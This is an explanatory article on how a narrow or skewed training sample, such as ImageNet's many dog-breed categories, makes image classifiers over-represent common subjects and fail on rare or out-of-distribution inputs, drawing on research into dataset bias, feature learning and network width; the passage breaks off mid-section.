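# Why an image model over-represents a narrow training sample, and why it fails outside that sample

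## Background: what an image model learns from and what lies outside it

Deep Dream alters pictures using a neural network trained to recognise objects. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described the procedure in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. Software changes a photograph to strengthen the patterns the network has detected in it, then repeats the step on the result. A photograph of a cloudy sky ended up full of animals, including hybrids that the post labelled "Admiral Dog" and "Dog-Fish". The post attributed this to the training data, which it described as mostly images of animals. Dog breeds alone made up about 12% of the categories.

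### How training works

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to 1. Deep Dream's network had 1,000 labels and divided its probability among them whatever the picture showed.

To train a classifier, engineers start with images and a correct label for each. They also choose a loss, a formula that measures how wrong the network's output is for one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

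Gradient descent sets the network's millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each weight, the training program computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and then repeats the process. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes GoogLeNet, the first of the "Inception" networks from which the Google post took its title. The paper reports training by stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a small random batch of images instead of the whole collection. The GoogLeNet team also reduced the step size by 4% after every eight passes through the data.

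An image model turns pixels into scores through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. According to the Google post, there are typically 10 to 30 layers. Each layer consists of units, and a unit's activation is how strongly it responds to a given picture. In image networks, most layers apply small filters at every position of the picture. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes a neuron, which is one filter at one position, from a channel, which is the same filter at all positions, and "unit" can mean either.

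A feature is a pattern that some part of a network has learned to respond to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the features of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. An early layer contains units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each covering a different orientation. Later layers respond to floppy ears or wheels, and one unit responds to dog heads seen from any angle. These later features combine earlier ones. A dog-head feature, for example, combines features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

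A network can learn to detect a feature that has no label in its training data. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They compared the regions where each unit responded most strongly with maps of the objects in the picture. The last of the network's 13 convolutional (filter-applying) layers has 512 units, which matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to airplanes, although the training labels included only related scenes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", not the airplane itself. On photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object pictures, this unit separated airplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. The classifier also depends on such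 units. When the team switched off the four most important units for "ski resort", which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%.

A unit does not always correspond to one kind of thing. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so they define a feature more generally, as a weighted combination of units in a layer. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how many apparent object detectors are really texture detectors. A network has to learn either kind of detector from its training sample, so the disagreement matters less to the sample's effect than it might seem.

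### The average that training lowers

Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the whole training set, a quantity that course notes from Duke University call the empirical training risk. Write xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label, w for the weights, f for the network and ℓ for the loss on one image. With N images the average is

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Each image counts for 1/N. Now sort the images into groups by any rule at all, for example by label, by background or by time of day, and let group k contain nₖ images. Collecting the terms of each group, then multiplying and dividing them by nₖ, gives

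L(w) = Σₖ πₖ Lₖ(w), with πₖ = nₖ/N

where Lₖ is the average loss within group k and πₖ is that group's share of the sample. The total loss is the sum of each group's share times its loss. The slope that gradient descent follows splits in the same way, so a kind of image influences the weights in proportion to how much of the sample it fills.

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the training images and another makes up 5%, and some change to the weights would lower the first group's average loss by 0.1 and raise the second's by 1. The average loss over all the images would change by −0.095 + 0.05 = −0.045. Because this average falls, gradient descent will favour the change, even though the rare group's loss rises ten times as much as the common group's falls.

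This formula uses the training shares by default, but they may not suit the task. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a medical risk model whose training data contain 10% of a minority group, while the region that will use the model contains 30%. Ordinary training optimises for a 10% share. They also show that this mismatch introduces no bias when the same predictor is best for both groups, so the shares matter to the extent that different groups need different weights.

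They often do when a shortcut works for the common group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test of this called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, so the background is nearly as good a clue as the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (about 1.2%) show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, attribute such results to the small contribution that rare groups make to the average loss. Rare groups also contribute little to average accuracy, so it can stay high even when a model fails on them. In a test set with the same 1.2% share, a classifier could get every waterbird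 on land wrong and still score 98.8%.

The Waterbirds experiment complicates that explanation. The network classified every training image correctly with almost no loss, so there was no trade-off left between common and rare images, and the weakness appeared only on new images. The trade-off became visible when Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting everything. Accuracy on the worst group then fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones, while the average on new images stayed at 95.7%. A small share of the training images can therefore lower a group's accuracy in two ways. If the network cannot fit every image, it fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. Even if it fits them all, it has only 56 examples of the rarest group from which to generalise.

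### Inside and outside the sample

A model's training distribution is the mix of inputs and labels that its training examples came from. Sampling is the choice of which examples enter the training set and how often each one appears. It includes decisions that look purely technical, such as how to crop images. One recipe in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* cuts random patches covering 8% to 100% of each picture, which changes how large objects appear to the network.

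An engineer wants to lower the average loss over all the images the model will ever be given. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this the true risk and note that the distribution of those images is unknown. If the training sample is large and comes from the same distribution, its average loss approaches the true risk, so lowering the training loss also lowers the true risk. If the distributions differ, this is no longer guaranteed. Some difference is normal, because no finite collection contains every variation in the world. A talk abstract from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained on pictures of people on the sidewalk, which could fail to detect jaywalkers.

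An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or very rare in the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate both cases with a self-driving car's traffic-sign detector. A car developed for the European market is not meant to handle Chinese signs. The detector may also fail to learn a sign from the car's own market if it occurs in only a few training images.

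Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data people use it on. The term applies to whole datasets, whereas "out-of-distribution" describes a single input, so a shift can occur even when no individual picture is unfamiliar. Three kinds of shift matter for image models.

In covariate shift, the pictures change, but the correct label for any given picture does not. In symbols, P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of a label given the picture, stays fixed. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, the training photographs show dogs sitting in front of grass, and a later photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", though much of what appeared with that label in training is missing.

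In label shift, the proportions of the classes, P(y), change while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes identifying 182 animal species in photographs from motion-activated cameras. The test cameras are different from the training cameras, and the relative frequency of species varies between cameras, so a species that is common in the training set may be rare at a new camera. In practice, different kinds of shift occur together, and these cameras also differ in lighting, angle and vegetation. Proportions can also change among groups within a class. For example, waterbirds on land could become common while the total number of waterbirds stayed the same.

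*Classes never seen.* A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" cannot correctly label a picture of a fox. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, concludes that a model should make no prediction for such inputs. The model should still make a prediction for the dog in the raincoat, since a correct label exists and a better model would find it.

Names for these shifts vary. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates changes in inputs, labels and semantic content, much as above. The 2021 survey treats "semantic shift" and "label shift" as synonyms. Hodge and colleagues define label shift as a change in label frequencies but illustrate it with an example in which a new class appears. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania classify changes in the mix of subpopulations as covariate shift.

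### Two problems with one cause

Over-representation means that the contents of the sample appear too often in a model's output, as the dogs did in the clouds. These contents may have no label of their own. When Mordvintsev and colleagues used a classifier to generate pictures of dumbbells, the pictures also showed muscular arms. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training set had an arm holding it. Failure to generalise means that the model is less accurate outside the sample, which researchers measure by testing it on images from another source.

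Both problems arise because training minimizes the average loss over the sample. The types of images that make up much of the sample therefore have the most influence on the weights, and images outside it have none.

Either problem can still occur without the other. A classifier may label ordinary photographs well, yet add many dogs to a picture of a cloud when someone uses its features to alter the picture, a use for which accuracy is not defined. A classifier trained on equal numbers of every class, but only on photographs taken by day, may fail on photographs taken at night without its mistakes favouring any one class.

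A lopsided sample also does not always reduce accuracy. If the weights stay fixed while the group shares change from πₖ to πₖ′, the average loss changes by Σₖ (πₖ′ − πₖ)Lₖ. It rises when the shares shift toward harder groups and falls when they shift toward easier ones. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses this effect for models of tabular data, but the algebra holds for any predictor. For example, a classifier that errs on 2% of common images and 40% of rare ones has an overall error rate of 3.9% if rare images make up 5% of the total. With its error rate on rare images still at 40%, the overall rate rises to 21% if they make up half of the total and falls to about 2.4% if they make up 1%.

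The two problems sometimes coincide. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that predictions often drift towards one default output as inputs move further from the training distribution. This default is close to the best output a network could give without using the picture. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that output gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training set. If those shares are unequal, the classifier can mislabel unfamiliar pictures and predict the common labels too often. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are images altered to mislead the network.

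## How an image dataset comes to contain too much of one thing

Deep Dream's network learned from the photographs of the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly object-recognition competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by its organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, explains how they chose the categories and images. They added most of the dogs when they revised the list of categories in 2012.

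### Choosing 1,000 categories

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a tree, so that "Yorkshire terrier" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". By August 2014 ImageNet contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The competition's organisers needed a shorter list that stayed fixed while ImageNet grew, so they selected 1,000 categories. No category could contain another, so the list could include "dog" or "beagle" but not both. This rule did not limit how many categories came from one branch of the tree, so a list without "dog" could include any number of breeds.

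For the 2010 competition, the organisers drew categories at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they began asking programs to locate objects as well as name them, so they changed 321 categories. They removed "New Zealand beach", for example, because it is hard to say where in a picture a beach begins and ends. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could make finer distinctions. The list then stayed the same, and GoogLeNet was trained on images from those categories two years later.

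The 2012 list has 120 dog breeds, which implies that about 30 were there already. A single revision therefore raised dogs' share of the categories from about 3% to 12%.

Dog breeds are hard to tell apart. Göring, Freytag and colleagues (2013) point out in *Fine-grained Categorization* that different breeds of husky look much alike, while Great Danes vary widely in fur colour. They entered a side task that ImageNet (2012) had announced in May of that year, devoted to telling 120 breeds apart, with 20,580 training images, or about 170 per breed. Their program scored 24.6% out of a possible 100%, and two rival teams scored 31.0% and 32.3%.

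The organisers' reason for choosing dogs is less clear. The essay *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* notes that earlier tests of this kind had used birds and styles of clothing, but gives no reason for the switch. In another essay on Deep Dream, Hawranke and Scherffig suggest that the organisers may have wanted something cute. They add that kennel clubs had already standardised the breeds, which makes dogs easier to sort into labelled categories. Russakovsky and colleagues mention only the need for finer distinctions. In 2013 fine-grained recognition moved to a separate competition, but the breeds stayed in the main list.

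### Finding the photographs

To fill a category, the ImageNet team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr and several search engines for the category's synonyms in WordNet. Search engines typically return no more than a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team also added words from parent categories to its queries, as in "whippet dog", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then read a definition of the category and voted on whether each image fitted it.

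This procedure can replace a rare thing with a common one. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked 20 experts to check 13,450 images from the 269 categories of wild animals. Only 2 of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, which is endangered and active at night. Almost all the others showed domestic ferrets in people's houses. Where a category covers several species, the search results determine which ones the dataset contains. For example, 62% of the "jay" images show the blue jay, which lives in the United States.

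The list of categories is skewed in the same way. It has 25 categories that each name a single species of bird, and 60% of those species occur in the United States, although only 8.4% of the world's bird species do. It also has 93 categories of mammals and 27 of insects, although there are about six thousand known species of mammal and a million of insect.

In total, 12.3% of the wild-animal images had the wrong label. That is hard to reconcile with the organisers' own check, where they found 5 errors in 1,500 images from the whole competition, or 0.3%. Even if every other label in the set that Luccioni and Rolnick examined were correct, the wild-animal errors would give it an error rate of about 3.3%. The most likely explanation is a difference in expertise, since someone who cannot tell two species apart will not notice that a label is wrong. Label counts are therefore only an approximate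 guide to what the images show.

### Balanced categories, unbalanced groups

The 2012 training set has 1,281,167 images, with 732 to 1,300 in each category, a much narrower range than the 668 to 3,047 of 2010. Even the largest 2012 categories each hold only 0.1% of the images. Groups of related categories differ far more in size. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), Wen, Lekkala and colleagues sorted 253 of the categories into ten groups and counted the training images in each. Five of the groups are shown here, with shares and averages calculated from those counts.

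| Group | Categories | Training images | Share of all training images | Images per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 116 | 145,273 | 11.3% | 1,252 |
| Birds | 52 | 67,441 | 5.3% | 1,297 |
| Insects | 27 | 35,100 | 2.7% | 1,300 |
| Monkeys | 13 | 16,900 | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| Cats | 8 | 10,400 | 0.8% | 1,300 |

There are 14 times as many images of dogs as of cats. The average dog category is slightly smaller than the overall average of 1,281 images per category, so the excess comes entirely from the number of dog categories. Wen and colleagues left out a few breeds. With all 120, at the same average size, the dogs' share would be 11.7%. Hawranke and Scherffig write that five of the ten largest categories are dogs, with the Yorkshire terrier first. That does not fit the 2012 set, where no category has more than 1,300 images and all 48 categories of insects, monkeys and cats have exactly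 1,300.

When categories are nearly equal in size, a group's share πₖ, which sets its weight in the average loss, is close to its number of categories divided by 1,000. Dividing a subject into more categories therefore gives it a larger share of the training set. Merging the labels afterwards does not remove the extra images. For an object-detection task in 2013, the same organisers drew up a list of 200 broader categories with a single entry for "dog", which reduced dogs from 12% of the categories to 0.5%. But they reused all the earlier training images that belonged to the new categories or their subcategories, including the pictures of the various dog breeds.

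Mordvintsev and colleagues exaggerated when they described their training data, the ILSVRC set, as mostly images of animals. Luccioni and Rolnick count 398 animal categories: 269 for wild animals, 127 for domestic breeds and 2 for extinct animals. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) sorts all 1,000 categories into 11 groups, and its five animal groups also add up to 398. At 1,300 images per category, animals could make up at most 517,400 training images, or 40.4%. They are the most common broad kind of subject in the set, but not a majority.

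Dogs are not the largest of those 11 groups. The "dogs" group has 130 categories, while the "devices" group has 172. The 130 must include some wild relatives, since the whole list has only 127 domestic breeds of any animal. Deep Dream nevertheless produced far more dogs than household appliances, so a group's size cannot be the whole explanation. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* suggests that household objects look too different from one another to have the same effect on which features the network learns.

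### Can a network tell web collections apart?

Later collections are much larger, and many have no fixed list of categories. YFCC has 100 million images from Flickr. Conceptual Captions, or CC, has 12 million images from the web with accompanying text. DataComp has a billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. If these collections were all fair samples of the same visual world, no program could identify which one a new image came from.

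Torralba and Efros turned this idea into a test in 2011 and called it "Name That Dataset". According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026), Torralba and Efros trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, using simple measurements of the image. It did significantly better than chance, which Torralba and Efros attributed to differences in the scenes, the style of photography and the framing of objects.

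Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It matched 84.7% of the images to the right collection, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

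Liu and He also added three collections, LAION (which, like DataComp, comes from Common Crawl), ImageNet, and a set of images from Wikipedia, and tried every combination of three out of the resulting six. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 combinations. The other four, the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION, had accuracies from 62.8% to 72.1%. Collections from the same source are evidently harder to tell apart.

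As a control, they divided images from YFCC at random into three invented datasets. The network could memorise small training sets perfectly, but on new images it scored about 33%, no better than chance. Its success with the real collections must therefore come from real differences between them. However, any slant in YFCC would be present in all three parts, so the classifier could not detect it. The same is true of any slant that real collections share. When two collections do differ, the test cannot show which one represents the world more accurately.

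The differences matter for training. Liu and He trained a network on each of the six collections, without labels, and measured its loss on all six. On every collection, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. On DataComp images, for example, the loss was 1.77 after training on DataComp and 2.67 after training on YFCC. Training on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, gave the lowest average loss.

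### What the differences consist of

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed most of the information from each image and trained a new model to identify which collection the image came from using what was left. They used the same three collections as Liu and He but trained for less time, so their accuracy on unaltered images was a little lower.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
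|---|---|
| The unaltered image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| The type of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by another model | 63.8% |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The slant also appears in generated pictures. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each collection, and a classifier identified with 77.6% accuracy which of the three generators had made each picture.

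They also used captions and object detectors to describe what the images contain. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, which they attribute to its single source, Flickr, where users mostly upload personal photographs and landscapes. DataComp has more products, logos and other digital graphics, often on plain backgrounds, and its images contain the fewest different objects. CC falls between the two.

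Filtering may partly explain which images DataComp over-represents. Its makers kept web images that resembled those in ImageNet, and Zeng and colleagues think this favoured pictures of a single object. The makers also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to select closely matched pairs. Selecting pairs this way tends to favour pictures that contain writing. Filtering can therefore give a collection of a billion images the biases of a much smaller one, even though nobody chose the larger collection's categories by hand.

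### Content or image size?

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the test largely measures the effects of resizing instead. The collections differ in typical image size, but a network usually needs all its inputs to be the same size. Resizing leaves faint traces that depend on an image's original dimensions, and a network can learn to recognise them.

To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to distinguish images from YFCC, CC and DataComp, with accuracies of 84% to 87%, and then tested them on computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks classified 75% to 83% of them as DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, they classified 49% to 57% as CC. In another experiment, the researchers shrank each photograph, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, which leaves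 mainly the damage done by resizing. Networks trained on these differences were 88% to 89% accurate, higher than those trained on the photographs themselves.

Liu and He had also considered low-level traces. They added noise to the images, blurred them and changed their colours, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, so they concluded that such traces were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that these changes leave the traces of resizing largely intact. When they reduced every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual size, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. That is still about twice the chance level, and some of the fall may come from lost detail.

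Saleknia and Sabokrou measured content alone using DINOv2, a network trained without labels that converts images into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar content. An algorithm sorted the images into three clusters without any information about their source. The best possible matching of clusters to collections put 47% of the images in the right cluster. The same method reached 82% on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten kinds of object. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the earlier results suggested. The correctly clustered images show the familiar themes of people and interiors for CC, commercial pictures for DataComp, and outdoor views for YFCC.

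Their experiments show convincingly that image size can produce high accuracy without any difference in content. But 47% probably underestimates how well content alone can separate the collections. Zeng and colleagues reached 63.8% using only captions, although the captioning model may have described small or blurry images differently. Clustering can also miss differences between collections, because it finds the most prominent divisions among the images, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, and these may not match the boundaries between collections.

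Low accuracy would not rule out a large excess of one thing either. Suppose two collections are identical except that dogs make up 12% of the first and 1% of the second. The best strategy is to assign every dog to the first collection and everything else to the second. This is right for 12% of the images in the first and 99% in the second, an average of 55.5%, so a twelvefold excess of dogs would raise accuracy only 5.5 percentage points above guessing.

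## How the sample decides which features a network learns

Two networks with the same design learn different features if they train on different photographs. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compares two such networks. One trained on ImageNet's ILSVRC photographs, which have 1,000 object labels, including dogs. The other trained on Places, which has 2.4 million photographs with 205 labels for scenes such as bedrooms and bookstores. Each network has 256 units in its last convolutional layer. In the ImageNet network, 15 of these units detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs, such as legs. In the Places network, 15 detected buildings.

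The 15 dog units make up 5.9% of the layer, about half of dogs' share of the training images. Counting the units for dog parts would raise that figure. The scene network also had 9 units for people and 6 for lamps, each tuned to a particular kind of lamp.

### Where the two networks differ

The difference between the networks grows from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 pictures through both, roughly half of them pictures of objects and half of scenes. For each layer, they picked the 100 pictures that activated it most strongly. In an early layer, object pictures made up 55% of these for the ImageNet network and 47% for the scene network. In the last layer before the output, the figures were 78% and 24%.

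Early features therefore depend much less on the sample than late ones do. Olah and colleagues found the same curve detectors in several network designs, and some low-level features that also form in networks trained on scenes, though they call their evidence anecdotal. The differences in late features affect accuracy. A scene classifier built on the ImageNet network's features was right 40.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the network trained on scenes.

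Changing the sample can also change what an existing unit responds to. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) continued training an ImageNet network on Places. A unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which often appear in scene categories such as "pasture" and "corral". When the researchers instead continued training a Places network on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, including one that had responded to hair.

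Training on a new sample mostly adapts features that the network already has. About half of the 256 units kept their concept, 139 in the move to Places and 135 in the move to ImageNet. Most of the others changed to something that looked similar. Of the 117 units that changed in the move to Places, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour.

A feature may also fail to form because the sample contains nothing to learn it from. The same team examined a network trained to restore the colours of photographs from grey versions, and found almost no units that detected colour.

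### What counts as a dog detector

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk label the units. For each unit, the workers saw the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly, named their common theme and marked any that did not fit. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the regions. This procedure gives little information about how a unit responds to the many other pictures that activate it less.

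Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that such labels are misleading. They studied AlexNet, the 2012 network whose design Zhou and colleagues had used. For one unit, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed Monarch butterflies, which would make it a Monarch detector by the 75% rule. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images in the test did not activate the unit at all. Even with the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something other than a Monarch.

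The last figure is partly a result of rarity. Monarchs were only 0.17% of the 721,536 images, so if 5% of the other images reached a given activation level, there would be about 36,000 of them. Rarity does not explain why 72 Monarchs failed to activate the unit. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories, not to the butterfly itself.

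The retraining study used an automatic method, network dissection, which has drawn similar criticism. It marks the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the areas that human annotators assigned to each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, and a score above 0.04 counts as a match. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this threshold surprisingly low, though Zhou, Bau and colleagues had reported that changing it affects the number of matches but not how the networks rank. The paper adds that a match does not show whether the network uses the unit for that concept. Bau and colleagues had already addressed this in 2020 by switching units off, as in their ski-resort test.

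"Dog detector" is therefore best read as a unit that responds most strongly to dogs. The count of 15 depends on the labelling method, but the difference between the two networks is more reliable because the researchers labelled both in the same way.

### Frequency and usefulness

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that a network learns whatever is most common in its sample. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues tested this on the scene network, using 8,220 photographs in which annotators had outlined and named every object. They found a correlation of 0.54 between how often each kind of object appeared and how many units detected it.

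They then measured each object's usefulness as the number of scene categories it identified better than any other object. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units. As a rough comparison, squaring the two correlations gives the share of the variation in the number of units that each measure accounts for, which is about 29% for frequency and 71% for usefulness. The two measures overlap because an object must appear in scenes to help identify them.

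Walls do little to help a network identify a bedroom, because many other indoor scenes have them too. Researchers removed objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the network's answer, and stopped just before the network failed to recognise the scene. The bed was still there in 87% of the bedrooms, but the walls were there in only 28%, although nearly every bedroom has walls.

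### How limited width favours common subjects

Frequent subjects crowd out rare ones because a network of limited width cannot learn every useful feature. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit by analysing a simple network that learns several tasks at once. The network reduces every input to N numbers, where N is its width, and then uses a separate set of weights to compute the answer for each task. Task k makes up a share πₖ of the training data and depends on its own list of features, which no other task uses.

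Each feature has an importance, written λ, which is the amount by which the task's loss falls if the network keeps that feature. The loss on task k is therefore the sum of the importances of the features that the network lacks. The average loss weights each task's loss by its share, just as it does for groups of images, so keeping feature j of task k lowers the average by

u = πₖ × λₖⱼ

Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. A network with room for N features reaches the lowest average loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility.

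For example, let groups A, B and C make up 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of a sample, and let each group have three features with importances 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The utilities are then as follows.

| Group | Share of sample | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.067 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

At width 3, the network keeps the features with utilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. Two of these are for group A, one is for B and none are for C. Replacing A's second feature with C's first would lower C's loss by 1 and raise A's by only 0.25, but the average loss would rise by 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. At width 4, the network also keeps C's first feature.

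Importance can matter as much as frequency. Suppose all three of A's features have importance 1, because A's images require three equally valuable distinctions. Each feature then has a utility of 0.6, and a network of width 3 learns only A's features. The network learns no feature of B until width 4, although B makes up 30% of the sample, and none of C until width 5.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training networks of various widths on 32 regression tasks, which require predicting numbers. Some tasks appeared much more often than others. The measured losses matched the predictions, and extra width helped mainly with the rare tasks. Training up to ten times longer brought no further improvement, so the narrow networks' worse results were not due to too little training.

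### Forgetting between rare examples

A rare task is also at a disadvantage because many training steps pass between its examples. To isolate this effect, the team withheld one rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied all the missed examples in a single batch, keeping the total number of examples the same. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned a little of the task from each batch, but updates for the common tasks overwrote it before the next. Wide networks retained enough of what they had learned to build on it.

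A task changes the weights only to the extent that the network has not yet learned it. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which they produce only small updates. A narrow network never learns them that well, so they keep changing its weights.

A rare feature can survive this only if it has a higher utility than the least useful of the common features that would otherwise fill the network. In the original example, at width 3, C's first feature has a utility of 0.1 and would have to displace A's second feature, which has a utility of 0.15, so the network would learn C's feature briefly and then lose it. At width 4, C's feature stays because it only has to displace B's second feature, which has a utility of 0.075.

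The team then looked for the same pattern in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They invented two tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain: comparing two symbols according to a hidden order, and addition in which totals wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They mixed examples into the training text at rates from about 1,000 per batch down to one every ten batches.

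Only the larger models learned the rarest versions of the tasks, and they also solved examples the researchers had kept out of training. Spacing also mattered, because the loss on the task was higher when the same number of examples arrived in clusters up to 100 batches apart.

Measurements of the weight updates suggest that interference is a cause. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from unrelated text often happened to point partly in the direction the comparison task needed. Their average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.10, where 0 means no overlap, though the similarity varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with a billion parameters, the average was close to zero.

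These experiments used regression and language tasks, not images. The language experiments varied how frequent a task was, but not how complex. Huang and colleagues present their account as one part of the explanation, since larger models can also represent more and may learn more from each example. Applying the theory to photographs requires a further simplification, because real groups of images share features, as dogs and cats share fur.

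In the closest test on images, Zhou, Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a scene network from 256 to 768 units and removed some later layers. The new network had units for many more distinct concepts, while its accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more concepts. These results fit the idea that narrow layers leave out useful features, but the researchers did not check whether the additional concepts were the rarer ones.

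### Frequency in a large language model

Frequency also predicts which features researchers can find in a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Their longest list had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were active at least once in a test on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

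The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which had a feature. Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. Longer lists of features included rarer concepts. A concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of active features. By this rule, finding a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a list with about a billion active features.

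The result does not show that Claude itself learns features in order of frequency. The autoencoder was trained on its own text, a mixture very similar to Claude's training text, and Templeton and colleagues could not tell which of the two mattered. A rare concept might be missing because the autoencoder had seen too little of it, even if Claude had learned it. For example, Claude could name every London borough, but the longest list of features covered only about 60% of them.

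### What 120 breed labels add

The labels determine which features are useful. Suppose that all 1,000 categories are the same size. A network that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, on every picture. Now suppose that it learns to recognise dogs but cannot tell the 120 breeds apart. Its lowest expected loss on a picture of a dog is then ln 120, or about 4.8, which it gets by giving each breed a probability of 1/120.

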